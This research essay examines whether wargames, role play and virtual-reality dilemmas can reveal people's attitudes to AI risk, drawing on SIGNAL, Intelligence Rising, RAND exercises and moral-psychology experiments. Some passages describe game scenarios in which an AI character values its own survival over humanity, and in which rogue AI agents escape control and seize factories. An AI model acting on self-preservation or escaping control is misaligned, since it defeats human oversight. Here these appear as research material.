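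Calling the game a serious study doesn't seem to fix the problem. Gundry gave 107 people the same puzzle, introducing it to some as an experiment on their grammatical preferences and telling the others to play however they liked. Accuracy was 46% in the first group and 47% in the second. But the two groups felt about equally that they were playing, so the label hadn't changed how they saw the task. A stronger framing might still have made them more careful.

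### One question about nuclear weapons, asked twice

The best evidence on how competitive games and surveys can disagree comes from research on nuclear war. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) studied whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. These weapons have limited effects, such as a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that disables equipment. Some strategists think they deter attacks, while others fear that leaders would be more willing to use them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is little evidence to settle the argument.

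Reddie and Goldblum asked players of SIGNAL, an online wargame for three people, this question. Each player runs an invented country on a map of hexagons and tries to get the highest relative score over five rounds. Players earn points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping territory. In each round, they place tokens on the map to show where they might act and lay cards face down to prepare possible actions, then decide which of those actions to carry out. They can bluff, and they can make and break alliances.

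Two of the three countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, they had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroys six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon, which destroys one hexagon, and a pulse weapon, which disables whatever is on one hexagon.

The survey asked 208 people to act as advisers to a national leader. In the scenario, a rival plans a military base in a neighbouring country, then someone launches a cyberattack, and finally there is a nuclear threat. As in the game, one randomly chosen group could recommend only high-yield weapons, while the other could also recommend tailored ones.

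Reddie and Goldblum analysed both with logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that something happens. If *p* is the probability of nuclear use, the formula is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + coefficient × *T*

*T* is 1 when tailored weapons are available and 0 when they aren't. Its coefficient was 1.316 in the survey and 0.021 in the game. To get percentages, we add the coefficient to the constant when *T* is 1, convert the result to odds, and divide the odds by one plus the odds.

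| | Log odds | Odds | Share with nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, high-yield only | −0.722 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Survey, tailored added | −0.722 + 1.316 = 0.594 | 1.81 | 64% |
| Game, high-yield only | 0.981 | 2.67 | 73% |
| Game, tailored added | 0.981 + 0.021 = 1.002 | 2.72 | 73% |

In the survey, tailored weapons multiplied the odds of nuclear use by about 3.7 and nearly doubled the share of people who recommended it, but in the game they made almost no difference.

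Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the game and the survey. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 9 in the game, and from a rise of about 19 points to a rise of about 45 in the survey. A direct test of the difference between the two coefficients gives a p-value below 0.001. The disagreement more likely comes from differences between the two methods or between the people who took part.

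### Why the game and the survey disagreed

Part of the answer may be that survey respondents could recommend as many policies as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. People are more likely to pick at least one nuclear option when the list has more of them. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only top recommendations, 9% of respondents without tailored weapons and 15% of those with them chose nuclear use, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Many respondents seem to have been willing to recommend a nuclear strike even though it wasn't their first choice.

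Players couldn't add options so cheaply. Preparing a card cost them a token, and using it could bring retaliation.

The rewards for winning are another likely cause. When relative scores decide the winner, destroying a rival's towns helps the attacker even if it adds nothing to her own score, and no one actually dies. A player who already has a weapon that destroys six hexagons may have little use for one that destroys a single hexagon. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) lists neutrality among the principles of such games, meaning that the rules shouldn't bias players on the question under study. Reddie and Goldblum say they designed SIGNAL to be competitive without forcing players to fight, but a relative score still gives players a reason to hurt each other.

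League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The models avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks occurred only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that a player's goal might matter a lot, but they ran each version only a few times and used no human players. The results are a reason to test how goals affect people, not evidence of how people would react.

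Interaction between players may also have masked the effect of the weapons. Unlike survey respondents, who react to a fixed story, a player faces two people who threaten, retaliate and break promises. In a preliminary analysis of SIGNAL, Reinhardt and colleagues found that games that started peacefully tended to stay peaceful, while games that started with nuclear use tended to see more of it. If the first few moves largely decide what follows, the exact weapons in each arsenal may matter less. Interaction may have had a similar effect in the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, where a rival's last move predicted players' choices better than their own willingness to take risks did.

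The two percentages also measure different things. The survey's 33% is a share of people, but the game's 73% is a share of games, each with two players who could use nuclear weapons. If two people independently had a 33% chance of using them, at least one would do so 55% of the time (1 − 0.67²). This could explain much of the game's higher starting point. It can't explain why tailored weapons had no effect in the game, because the same calculation for the survey's other group gives 87%, well above 55%.

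Reddie and Goldblum also report results by player, but these don't solve the problem. For nuclear use, the constant and the coefficient are exactly the same as in the analysis by game, as they would be if both nuclear-armed players in a game had been given the same result. The separate figures for first use are more informative. About 36% of nuclear-armed players were the first to use nuclear weapons, with or without tailored weapons. But only one of the two in each game can be first, so this share can't exceed 50%.

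Nuclear use in the game was already at 73%, so it had less room to rise than in the survey. If tailored weapons had multiplied the odds of use by 3.7, as they did in the survey, use would still have risen to about 91%.

Finally, the players and the survey respondents may have differed. The players came from a university laboratory, the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and a convenience sample, while the survey was a separate study. Controlling for age, sex, education and politics hardly changed either result, but the groups could have differed in other ways, such as how much they like competitive games.

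Politics also mattered differently in the two studies. More conservative respondents had about 1.9 times the odds of recommending nuclear use, but the number of more conservative players in a game was not clearly related to whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Each game's result combined three people's choices, which would weaken any such relationship. Still, a researcher would have learned little about people's outlook from this game.

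### The last round

SIGNAL's players knew that the game would end after five rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player who has held back for fear of retaliation can strike in that round without facing any. Reddie and Goldblum therefore repeated the analysis without each game's final round.

The coefficient rose about tenfold, from 0.021 to 0.214. But the gap in nuclear use, now 61% without tailored weapons and 66% with them, was still not statistically significant.

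The increase depends on few games. The published figures imply that players waited until the last round to use nuclear weapons in 25 games with only high-yield weapons and 16 games with tailored ones. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. About one game in ten turned nuclear only in the last round, so that round clearly affected how often players used nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear that it hid an effect of tailored weapons.

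Deleting the last round doesn't remove its influence on earlier rounds. A player who expects an attack in round five has a reason to attack in round four, and her rival may expect that too.

### Why neither answer is the true one

Reddie and Goldblum used the survey as a benchmark because there was no real record to compare the game with. The survey could also be wrong, so the difference between the two doesn't show that the survey exaggerated the danger and the game corrected it. Survey respondents had no opponent and nothing to lose by making a reckless recommendation, while players had an opponent but could lose only points.

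Another difference is that the survey recorded what people would put on a list of recommendations, while the game recorded what happened when they competed under one set of rules. Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that tailored weapons may have made no difference in the game because both sides had them, or because having nuclear weapons at all matters more than having a particular kind. If so, both results could be accurate, the game's for contests between equals and the survey's for how acceptable people find smaller weapons.

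A survey can show whether people think AI companies should slow down. A competitive game may show what the same people do when slowing down means losing, which is also worth knowing but is not their attitude to AI risk. Exercises about AI races often put players under the same pressure to win, so their results also need caution as evidence of what players think.

### Rules for a game about AI risk

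A game meant to measure attitudes should have no winner, or several ways to win that call for different moves. Having several goals isn't enough if one move can serve them all. SIGNAL rewarded building, resources and territory, but attacking a rival could help with all three. In a game about an AI company, one player might succeed by earning the most money, another by earning the public's trust and another by making a scientific discovery. A player should be able to reach each goal by releasing models either quickly or slowly. The designer could test this by having a simple program play thousands of games with each strategy, then adjust the rules until both work equally well.

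As in the vote on the AI bill, neither the scoring nor the story should favor either caution or speed. If a quick release leads to a dramatic launch, a delay could lead to an equally interesting scene in which testers report what they found.

The researcher could randomly split a few players into three groups, giving one bonus points for speed, another bonus points for caution and the third no bonus. If 30%, 70% and 50% of them delay, respectively, the points move the result by 20 percentage points in either direction. If the three groups choose alike, players are probably paying little attention to the score. This comparison could be part of the randomised test that any new game needs.

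Players also shouldn't know when the game will end. If an untested model can cause an accident two rounds after its release, a player who knows that round six is the last can release one in round five without risk. The designer can end every game after the same number of rounds to keep results comparable, but tell players only that the game will last between five and ten rounds.

After each move, the researcher could privately ask the player what she personally thinks the company should do. Suppose 70% of players release a model but only 40% say they favour releasing it. The 30-point gap gives a rough idea of how much the rules and the player's role affected the moves, although some players may have chosen their private answers to look good. The questions could also affect later moves, because a player who has just said she favours caution may want to act consistently. To check for this,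 the researcher could ask half the players after every move and the others only at the end.

However, a researcher who measures attitudes by the private answer is asking a direct question again, and AI company staff can no longer say their answer was only a move in a game.

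## Reading opinions from role play by AI professionals

Players whom the organisers have told to act as somebody else aren't free to follow their own opinions, even in a game without points. Tabletop exercises give people such roles, and AI professionals, including staff of AI companies, already take part in them. But a role might let a nervous employee say things that she wouldn't say in her own name.

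### A round of *Intelligence Rising*

In *Intelligence Rising*, four teams take the roles of the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team usually has two or three players. A session takes about four hours, and each half-hour round represents two years.

Every team has a budget and scores for military power, cyber power and "soft" power, meaning influence. A company team might go through a round like this:

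1. It negotiates with the other teams, and offers the US government help with cyberdefence in return for lighter regulation.
2. It chooses two actions and describes them in its own words. At least one has to be public, so it announces an institute for AI safety and secretly tries to hack its Chinese rival.
3. It divides its researchers between basic research, which unlocks more advanced AI, and products, which raise its scores. Safety research competes for the same people.
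4. The facilitator collects every team's choices before anyone can react to them, rolls dice to see which actions succeed, and tells the players how the world has changed.

The player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, gives two ways to win. A team can hold one of its scores three points above the next highest for a full turn, or it can safely develop "transformative" AI, which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or a team develops transformative AI without enough safety work.

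Players can attempt almost anything, so the facilitator has to judge how likely each action is to work. Facilitators also judge how safe an advanced AI system is, and their methods have varied.

### What the records contain

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their lessons on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Only four were for AI companies, or roughly 40 people at the usual 8 to 12 players per game. The published findings don't separate these players from the students, insurers, think-tank staff and others who played.

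The findings come from the memories of three facilitators. Each listed the patterns that seemed to recur, and the three then sorted their lists together with the help of a colleague who had not run any of the games. Written records existed for 17 games, on a form where the facilitator told the story of the game and rated the prominence of 11 themes, such as espionage. A form like this can show that the Alphabet team kept a project secret, but not that one of its three players argued against secrecy.

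Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that company teams stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Some put most of their researchers into basic research until transformative AI was close, then hurried to catch up on safety or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although players sometimes agreed to pause development earlier.

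### Why nobody waited

The players were probably quite worried about AI, despite how they played. Many of them knew the arguments about AI safety well, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. If 40 teams faced the final choice and none of them waited, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of such teams would wait. The share of players who were worried about AI must have been much higher than that.

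Players may instead have acted as they believe real companies act. They seem to have done this with China, because the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, though nobody had told them to. Someone who thinks real companies promise safety while racing each other would play a company that way, whatever her own attitude to AI risk.

The rules also gave teams a reason not to wait. Suppose that in the last round a team's system has a 70% chance of being safe, and a rival will deploy a system with a 60% chance of being safe whatever the team does. For simplicity, assume the two chances are independent.

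| | Chance that the team wins | Chance that everyone loses |
|---|---|---|
| The team waits | 0% | 40% |
| The team deploys too | 42% (0.7 × 0.6) | 58% |

A player will deploy if they want to win and wait if they mainly want the invented world to survive. As in SIGNAL, the competitive wargame about nuclear weapons, the incentive to win can outweigh the player's own opinions.

Other findings depend even more on the games' design. The designers wanted companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, so it is unsurprising that companies outpaced governments in most games.

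Cautious moves are just as hard to interpret. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suggest this could reflect a player's personal views or "a team's cynical play for 'soft power'".

The games' rules and the players' beliefs about companies explain the refusal to wait better than a lack of worry does. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because the rules were much the same in every game and the published records don't include the players' own opinions.

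### The missing evaluation

The organisers did survey players' opinions before and after play, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game's originator, Shahar Avin, works. The page says publications will follow "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues refer to a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and colleagues, but it doesn't appear to have come out by December 2026, so there are no public figures on how players' views changed.

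The available evidence is the facilitators' impression that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible". They also noticed that players worried about privacy and disinformation in the early rounds and about catastrophe later. But the AI in the game becomes more dangerous as the game goes on, so players who were simply following the story would have shifted their worries in the same way.

The game also has two stated purposes that are in tension: to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", and to study how players think about such developments.

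### How a role affects judgement

A role can change what a player believes as well as what she does. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of the game and cites two experiments on this effect. In one, people given the same data made different forecasts depending on the job they were told to imagine.

The other line of research they cite, by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues, is more useful to a designer. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), pairs of people read the same documents about a road accident and tried to agree on compensation, one as the injured motorcyclist and the other as the driver. When they learned their roles before reading, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have affected how people read the evidence.

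An engineer who plays a regulator may therefore find a worrying test result more convincing than if she were playing a company executive. If a researcher asks for her opinion while she is still in role, she could give a sincere answer that she wouldn't give the next morning.

Some roles are also harder to play than others. Players of *Intelligence Rising* came mostly from Europe and the US, and were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The facilitators doubt that feeling more comfortable made anyone's portrayal more accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching to a president of the other party after an election in the game.

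Players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, which the facilitators took as a sign of how uncertain the real future is. The variation may also have arisen because the players, who tended to be young and highly educated, understood one party better than the other. Similarly, a safety researcher at an AI company who plays a head of sales may produce a caricature, which would reveal something about how safety researchers see the sales department but little about either group's attitudes to AI risk.

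Facilitators also influence how the game goes. The three facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* helped design the game, judged what happened in it and wrote the paper about it, and they acknowledge all of these as limitations. When a US government team tried to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator made the team pass extra checks to represent resistance from Congress or the courts. The facilitators later listed the difficulty of nationalisation in the West among the recurring trends. Players who see an action fail in round two will also be less likely to try it in round four, whether or not they think it is a good idea.

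### Dice that choose an AI's values

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise based on its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems that improve themselves become superhuman by the end of 2027. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the US president, one played the whole "AI safety ecosystem", and Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

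Adler rolled dice to decide what his character, an AI, valued. It wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. He then had to pursue that goal as cleverly as he could, though he admitted that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's.

Everyone knew those moves came from the dice, so nobody would mistake them for Adler's own values. They may still show how he thinks a misaligned AI would behave. A player who draws the role of chief executive is also acting out an assigned role, but observers are more likely to forget this because a chief executive's decisions look like ones the player might really favour.

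Adler published *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. The post is direct evidence that one experienced professional came away with a different view. We can't tell from it how common this is, because people whose views stayed the same have less reason to write about it.

The dice are the most promising part of the exercise for measurement. If a game sets goals at random, researchers can compare players who got different goals and see how much the goals affected their choices. They would need many sessions, since each has only one AI player, but they could also randomize the goals of every company and government.

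### Asking officials what they would recommend

The research organisation RAND keeps players closer to their own judgement in its "Day After" exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions with 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and most of the others were analysts. They acted as senior members of the National Security Council and advised the president. RAND calls this "light roleplay" because participants represented a department's interests without having to imitate anyone who had run it.

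The two-hour exercise has two turns. At the start, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, robots and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The facilitator then asks the group to look back at its first recommendations.

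The role play has no points or winner, so the incentive effect should be small. But recommendations depended on the facts of the story. Participants who suspected that China was behind the attack treated it as an act of war, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted to work with China to contain it. Two people with the same attitude to AI risk could give opposite advice if they suspected different attackers.

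*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) comes closest to linking participants' recommendations with their attitudes. Its six sessions used a scenario in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year, and a US company then says it has built such a system and asks for government support. Participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about danger to humanity were more willing to give up some of the US advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

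An attitude measure should detect that kind of difference. However, participants expressed their worries and recommendations in the same discussion, so the worries may partly be reasons they gave for advice they already favoured. The published summary also omits how many people took each side.

RAND's other reports describe groups in a similar way. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a model from a company that the government had funded, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. The report describes the questions that dominated discussion and the priorities that emerged, but not what each official thought before, during or after the session.

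This suits RAND's purpose of finding out what governments need to prepare, but it means that even a large series reveals little about individuals. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions on an AI-designed virus with 119 participants in total, enough for a modest survey if each had filled in a private questionnaire. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these simulations, some of them for industry leaders.

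| Exercise | What players have to do | What the public record contains | What it shows about one player's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | Pursue the goals of a government or company | Patterns that facilitators remembered or noted | Very little, since teams act together |
| AI Futures Project | Pursue a character's goals, which dice may set | Accounts by players such as Adler | Only what the player chooses to write |
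| RAND's "Day After" | Advise a leader, in a light role | Themes from notes on the discussion | Some reasons behind recommendations, usually without names or numbers |

The organisers may have richer data on file. Girven, who works on the RAND series, says that each run adds "the discussions, decisions, and moments of hesitation". Hesitation is hard to interpret, though, because an official who pauses before recommending a shutdown might doubt that it is right, or might be trying to remember who has the legal authority to order one.

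### Saying what "a company" would do

Some researchers would see the role as a help rather than a source of error. In a projective method, people talk about somebody else and, in theory, reveal their own views without quite meaning to. An employee who would never say "I'd hide a bad test result to make the launch date" might have her character do it, because she could say she was only playing a role.

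The classic example is from market research. For *Projective Techniques in Marketing Research* (1950), the psychologist Mason Haire asked women why they disliked instant coffee, and most blamed the flavour. He then asked other women to describe the shopper who had written a shopping list. Half saw a list with instant coffee and half saw the same list with ground coffee. In the instant coffee group, 48% described the shopper as lazy, compared with 4% in the ground coffee group. Haire also looked in kitchen cupboards, and women who had criticised the shopper were less likely to have instant coffee at home.

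Robert Fisher tested the idea more directly in *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993). Across three studies, he compared what people said about themselves with what they said about others. Indirect questions reduced social desirability bias on topics where people cared how others saw them, and made no significant difference on neutral ones. We'd expect this if people attribute to others the views they are reluctant to admit holding themselves.

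We would also expect this if people think they are better than others. Someone who believes she is less greedy than her colleagues will describe them as greedier, but only on topics where greed looks bad. The difference between her two answers would then show her opinion of her colleagues.

People's guesses about others contain some information about themselves. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed thought 62% of others would agree, while those who refused thought 33% would.

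In principle, a researcher could use such a gap to work backwards from guesses to opinions. If a group's average guess were 45%, the share of the group who would agree themselves would be:

(45 − 33) / (62 − 33) = 41%

But the result depends heavily on the two figures from the original experiment. If those who refused had guessed 38% instead of 33%, the same calculation would give 29%. Nobody knows the right figures for AI risk. Finding them would require honest direct answers from AI company staff, which would make the indirect question unnecessary.

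Guesses can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. They rated themselves at 5.3 on an 11-point scale and the average student at 7.1. A researcher who treated their answers about other students as their own views would have overestimated how comfortable they were. Staff at an AI company could make the same mistake about each other if many privately want to slow down but each assumes that colleagues don't.

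The main objection is that staff may be describing companies accurately. Haire's shoppers knew only what was on the woman's shopping list, so they had to rely on their own ideas to describe her. An AI company employee has seen real launch decisions, and may have her character hide a bad result because she once saw a manager do it. Her move would be valuable evidence about that company, but it wouldn't show that she approves of hiding results.

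Role play may encourage this kind of accuracy. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people forecast the outcomes of conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position, but groups who acted out the roles and responded to each other predicted the real decisions much better. If role play makes people good at reproducing what others would do, their moves are weaker evidence of what they would want to do themselves.

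Role play is therefore better for finding out how staff think AI companies behave than what they think companies should do. Researchers can study both together if they ask about each separately.

### A protocol with private ballots

The simplest improvement to existing exercises is to have each player vote in private. If two players on a team want to deploy and one wants to wait, the game's record shows only the decision to deploy, while individual ballots would also show the disagreement.

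The organisers would first give players a concrete case, such as a new model whose behaviour external testers can't yet predict. Each player would say whether a company should delay the release by six months and what most AI companies would actually do. Everyone would then read the background material before receiving a role, because Babcock's experiment suggests that people read more fairly when they don't yet have a side.

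The organisers should assign roles by lot. People who volunteer to play the safety campaigner are likely to be more worried than people who volunteer to play the chief executive, so their choices would differ even if roles had no effect. RAND sometimes gives former senior officials roles they know from experience, which makes the discussion more realistic but makes it impossible to separate the players' own opinions from the effect of their roles. The facilitator should be someone other than the game's designer, should not see the ballots, and should follow written rules on how hard each common action is.

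Before each team discussion during play, each player would write down, in character, what her team should do, and predict again what a real company would do. If players in company roles mostly choose what they predict real companies would do, whatever they wanted on the first ballot, their choices probably reflect their beliefs about companies. If players who favoured delay at the start also choose it more often in role, their choices partly reflect their own opinions.

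After the last round, the players need to step out of role. They could take off their name badges, leave the team tables and have a short break. The final ballot would open with an instruction to set the character aside, then repeat the two questions asked at the start.

Suppose 96 people play in 12 games of eight, half of them in company roles and half in government roles, with these results:

| Share who favour delay | Company roles | Government roles |
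|---|---|---|
| Before play, as themselves | 50% | 50% |
| During play, in role | 20% | 60% |
| After play, as themselves | 48% | 56% |

The 40-point gap during play is the effect of the roles, including any difference in how the rules reward companies and governments. A researcher who looked only at the company teams' moves would have estimated support for delay at 20%, although half the players favoured it. The 8-point gap at the end suggests that the roles still had a small effect, but with 48 people in each group it could easily be due to chance.

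The overall rise from 50% to 52% is also less certain than it would be in a survey of 96 separate people, because players in the same game hear the same arguments and see the same events. If a fifth of the variation in the final ballots comes from which game people played in, the average is about as precise as one from 40 independent people (96 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 40).

A small change in the average can also hide larger changes that cancel out. The Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched each person's answers before and after the discussion. Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. A game for AI company staff and the public should therefore match ballots by person, using codes instead of names, and report results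 separately by level of knowledge.

The final ballot has to come before the debrief. In the early version of *Intelligence Rising*, the debrief began as soon as play ended. The facilitator revealed what had happened in secret, and players discussed what had surprised them. This helps people learn, but a player who has just found out that her closest ally was cheating may answer a question about trusting AI companies differently.

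## Measuring how immersion changes the answers

Even with no points to win and no role to play, a player may answer differently after half an hour in a convincing game world than she would on paper. If the paper version has the same events and choices, that difference is the immersion effect. If a blackout in the game makes players more cautious, but reading about it would have made them just as cautious, the effect comes from the story rather than from immersion.

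### How immersion could change an answer

Immersion could change what people say about AI risk in several ways, and not all of them increase worry. The directions in this table are mostly inferences from research on other subjects.

| Route | Likely push on answers about AI risk |
|---|---|
| Stronger emotion | Fear pushes towards caution, anger towards taking the risk |
| A vivid outcome that feels more probable | Towards caution, unless the outcome is hard to picture |
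| Less counter-arguing | Towards whatever the story implies |
| Heavier mental load | Towards the default option or a simple rule |
| Identification with a character | Towards what would help that character |

Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted some Americans to dwell on their fear and others on their anger. They reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) that the fearful group gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry group. A game in which a rival company cheats could therefore make players angry, and less worried about AI, when the designer expects them to be frightened.

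Imagining an event can also make it seem either more or less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while students who struggled to picture vague symptoms thought they were less likely to. A slow loss of human control over the economy is harder to picture than an AI crashing a power grid, so a game that asks players to imagine that loss might make it seem less likely.

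People who are absorbed in a story also question it less. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock asked readers to mark the parts of a story that seemed false to them. The more absorbed readers marked fewer parts and held beliefs closer to those in the story. An absorbed player is similarly less likely to ask why the company in the game never tested its model.

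Working the controls, following the plot and deciding before time runs out all add to a player's mental load. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 26 experiments, including one in which 60 people faced dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Under heavy load, 20% of choices favoured harming the one person, compared with 33% under light load. In another experiment, drivers in a simulator had two seconds to steer away from five pedestrians and towards one, and only 43% steered. Many of the other drivers may not have decided anything. If a game about AI releases the model automatically when the timer runs out, overloaded players will appear unconcerned about the risk.

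Identification differs from the role effect because players can feel for a character they aren't playing. Players may favour a quick release if the most memorable character is a patient waiting for an AI-designed drug, or a delay if that character is a nurse whose hospital lost power.

### The same dilemma in text and in virtual reality

Research on moral dilemmas comes closest to testing the effect of immersion, because researchers can present the same dilemma in a few sentences or stage it in a virtual world. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one.

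For *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) gave people four dilemmas of this kind twice, once as text and once as animated scenes on an ordinary monitor. The sessions were about 100 days apart on average. The 34 people in the analysis chose the sacrifice in an average of 76% of the dilemmas as text and 95% as animated scenes. The scenes also caused a stronger skin response, a sign of emotional arousal. Patil and colleagues had predicted that arousal would make people *less* willing to sacrifice anyone.

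Order may have mattered too. Of the 19 people who read the dilemmas first, 11 chose the sacrifice more often on screen. Of the 15 who started on screen, four did so and one chose it less often. The difference between the two orders was borderline (p = 0.06), but it suggests that people who have acted in a vivid scene may later give written answers that match what they did. Questionnaire answers may therefore agree with choices in a game only because people played the game first.

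Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) found a much larger gap in *Virtual Morality*. They used the footbridge version of the dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. Half of their participants read about it, and the other half stood on a virtual bridge, wearing a headset and holding a joystick.

| Experiment | People | Chose the sacrifice in text | Chose it in the virtual version |
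|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, trolley-type dilemmas | 34 | 76% | 95% |
| Francis and colleagues, footbridge, students | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, footbridge, public | 60 | 10% | 63% |
| Footbridge experiment in Pucci and Gagliardi's review | 107 | 31% | 43% |
| Trolley experiment in the same review | 60 | 77% | 82% |

All five gaps are in the same direction, though the last two are small enough to be due to chance. Pucci and Gagliardi also describe two experiments on driving dilemmas, with 85 and 93 people, in which answers differed little between text and 3D scenes or between a desktop screen and a headset.

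Even the large gaps can't be attributed to immersion alone. Patil and colleagues asked readers whether the sacrifice was "appropriate", but had players act. Players also watched the victims die after each choice, which could have affected their next choice. Francis and colleagues asked readers whether they would push the man, and only 10% in each group said yes, so the wording of the question doesn't explain their result. But in the headset, a voice told players that they could save the people by pushing him and added, "If you're going to push him, do it now, but it is your choice." The people on the track also shouted for help. Readers heard neither the voice nor the shouting, which may explain part of the gap.

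One team in the review made the consequences of doing nothing easier to see and hear, and another built a device that let people feel the push. Neither addition made people more willing to push, which suggests that immersion itself doesn't drive them towards the sacrifice. Emotion doesn't explain the choices well either. Heart rates rose by five or six beats a minute in the headset, but Francis and colleagues found that this didn't predict who pushed. In an earlier virtual trolley experiment with 293 people, the more aroused players were less likely to choose the sacrifice.

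A designer therefore can't tell from these experiments which way an immersive game would move opinions on AI. The experiments do show that people can answer the same problem very differently when its presentation changes.

### Is a virtual choice closer to a real one?

Nearly all the papers Pucci and Gagliardi reviewed justify using virtual reality on the grounds that it resembles real life more closely than text does. Checking this claim requires a real dilemma to compare against.

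Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) created a real dilemma for *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Each student entered a laboratory with five mice in one cage and one mouse in another. An experimenter said that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal electric shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Of 192 students, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of 83 others who only imagined the scene said they would. The real situation moved people in the same direction as virtual reality had.

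No mouse got a shock, and many students suspected that none would. When asked afterwards how certain they had been of this, they gave an average of 55%. Excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because the students who imagined the scene were those left over once the first group was full.

Real choices don't always differ from imagined ones in that direction. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) cite their earlier experiment, in which people could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal. Among British participants, 91% said they would do it, but 80% did when the meals were real. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied, in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of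 Mice?*, that the meals were a gift that existed only because of the experiment, and that the children were on another continent.

Making the dilemma real therefore made people more willing to intervene in one experiment and less willing in the other. If virtual reality always makes them more willing, it will bring their answers closer to real conduct in some cases and further from it in others. The proper test would put the same people through one dilemma in text, in virtual reality and for real, and none of these experiments did that. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which physical torture of a terrorist was 69.6% more common in virtual reality than in text. That could show how people would behave in a real interrogation, or what they try when they know nobody can get hurt.

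Plain questions may also predict conduct better than the mouse experiment first suggested. Both groups of students in that experiment answered ten written dilemmas. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets reported that these answers predicted the choices of the group that imagined the mice, but not of the group that faced apparently real shocks. Two other researchers tested whether those two relationships differed and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets accepted this and called the test "dramatically underpowered". The claim about *Eternagram*, the climate game, had the same flaw.

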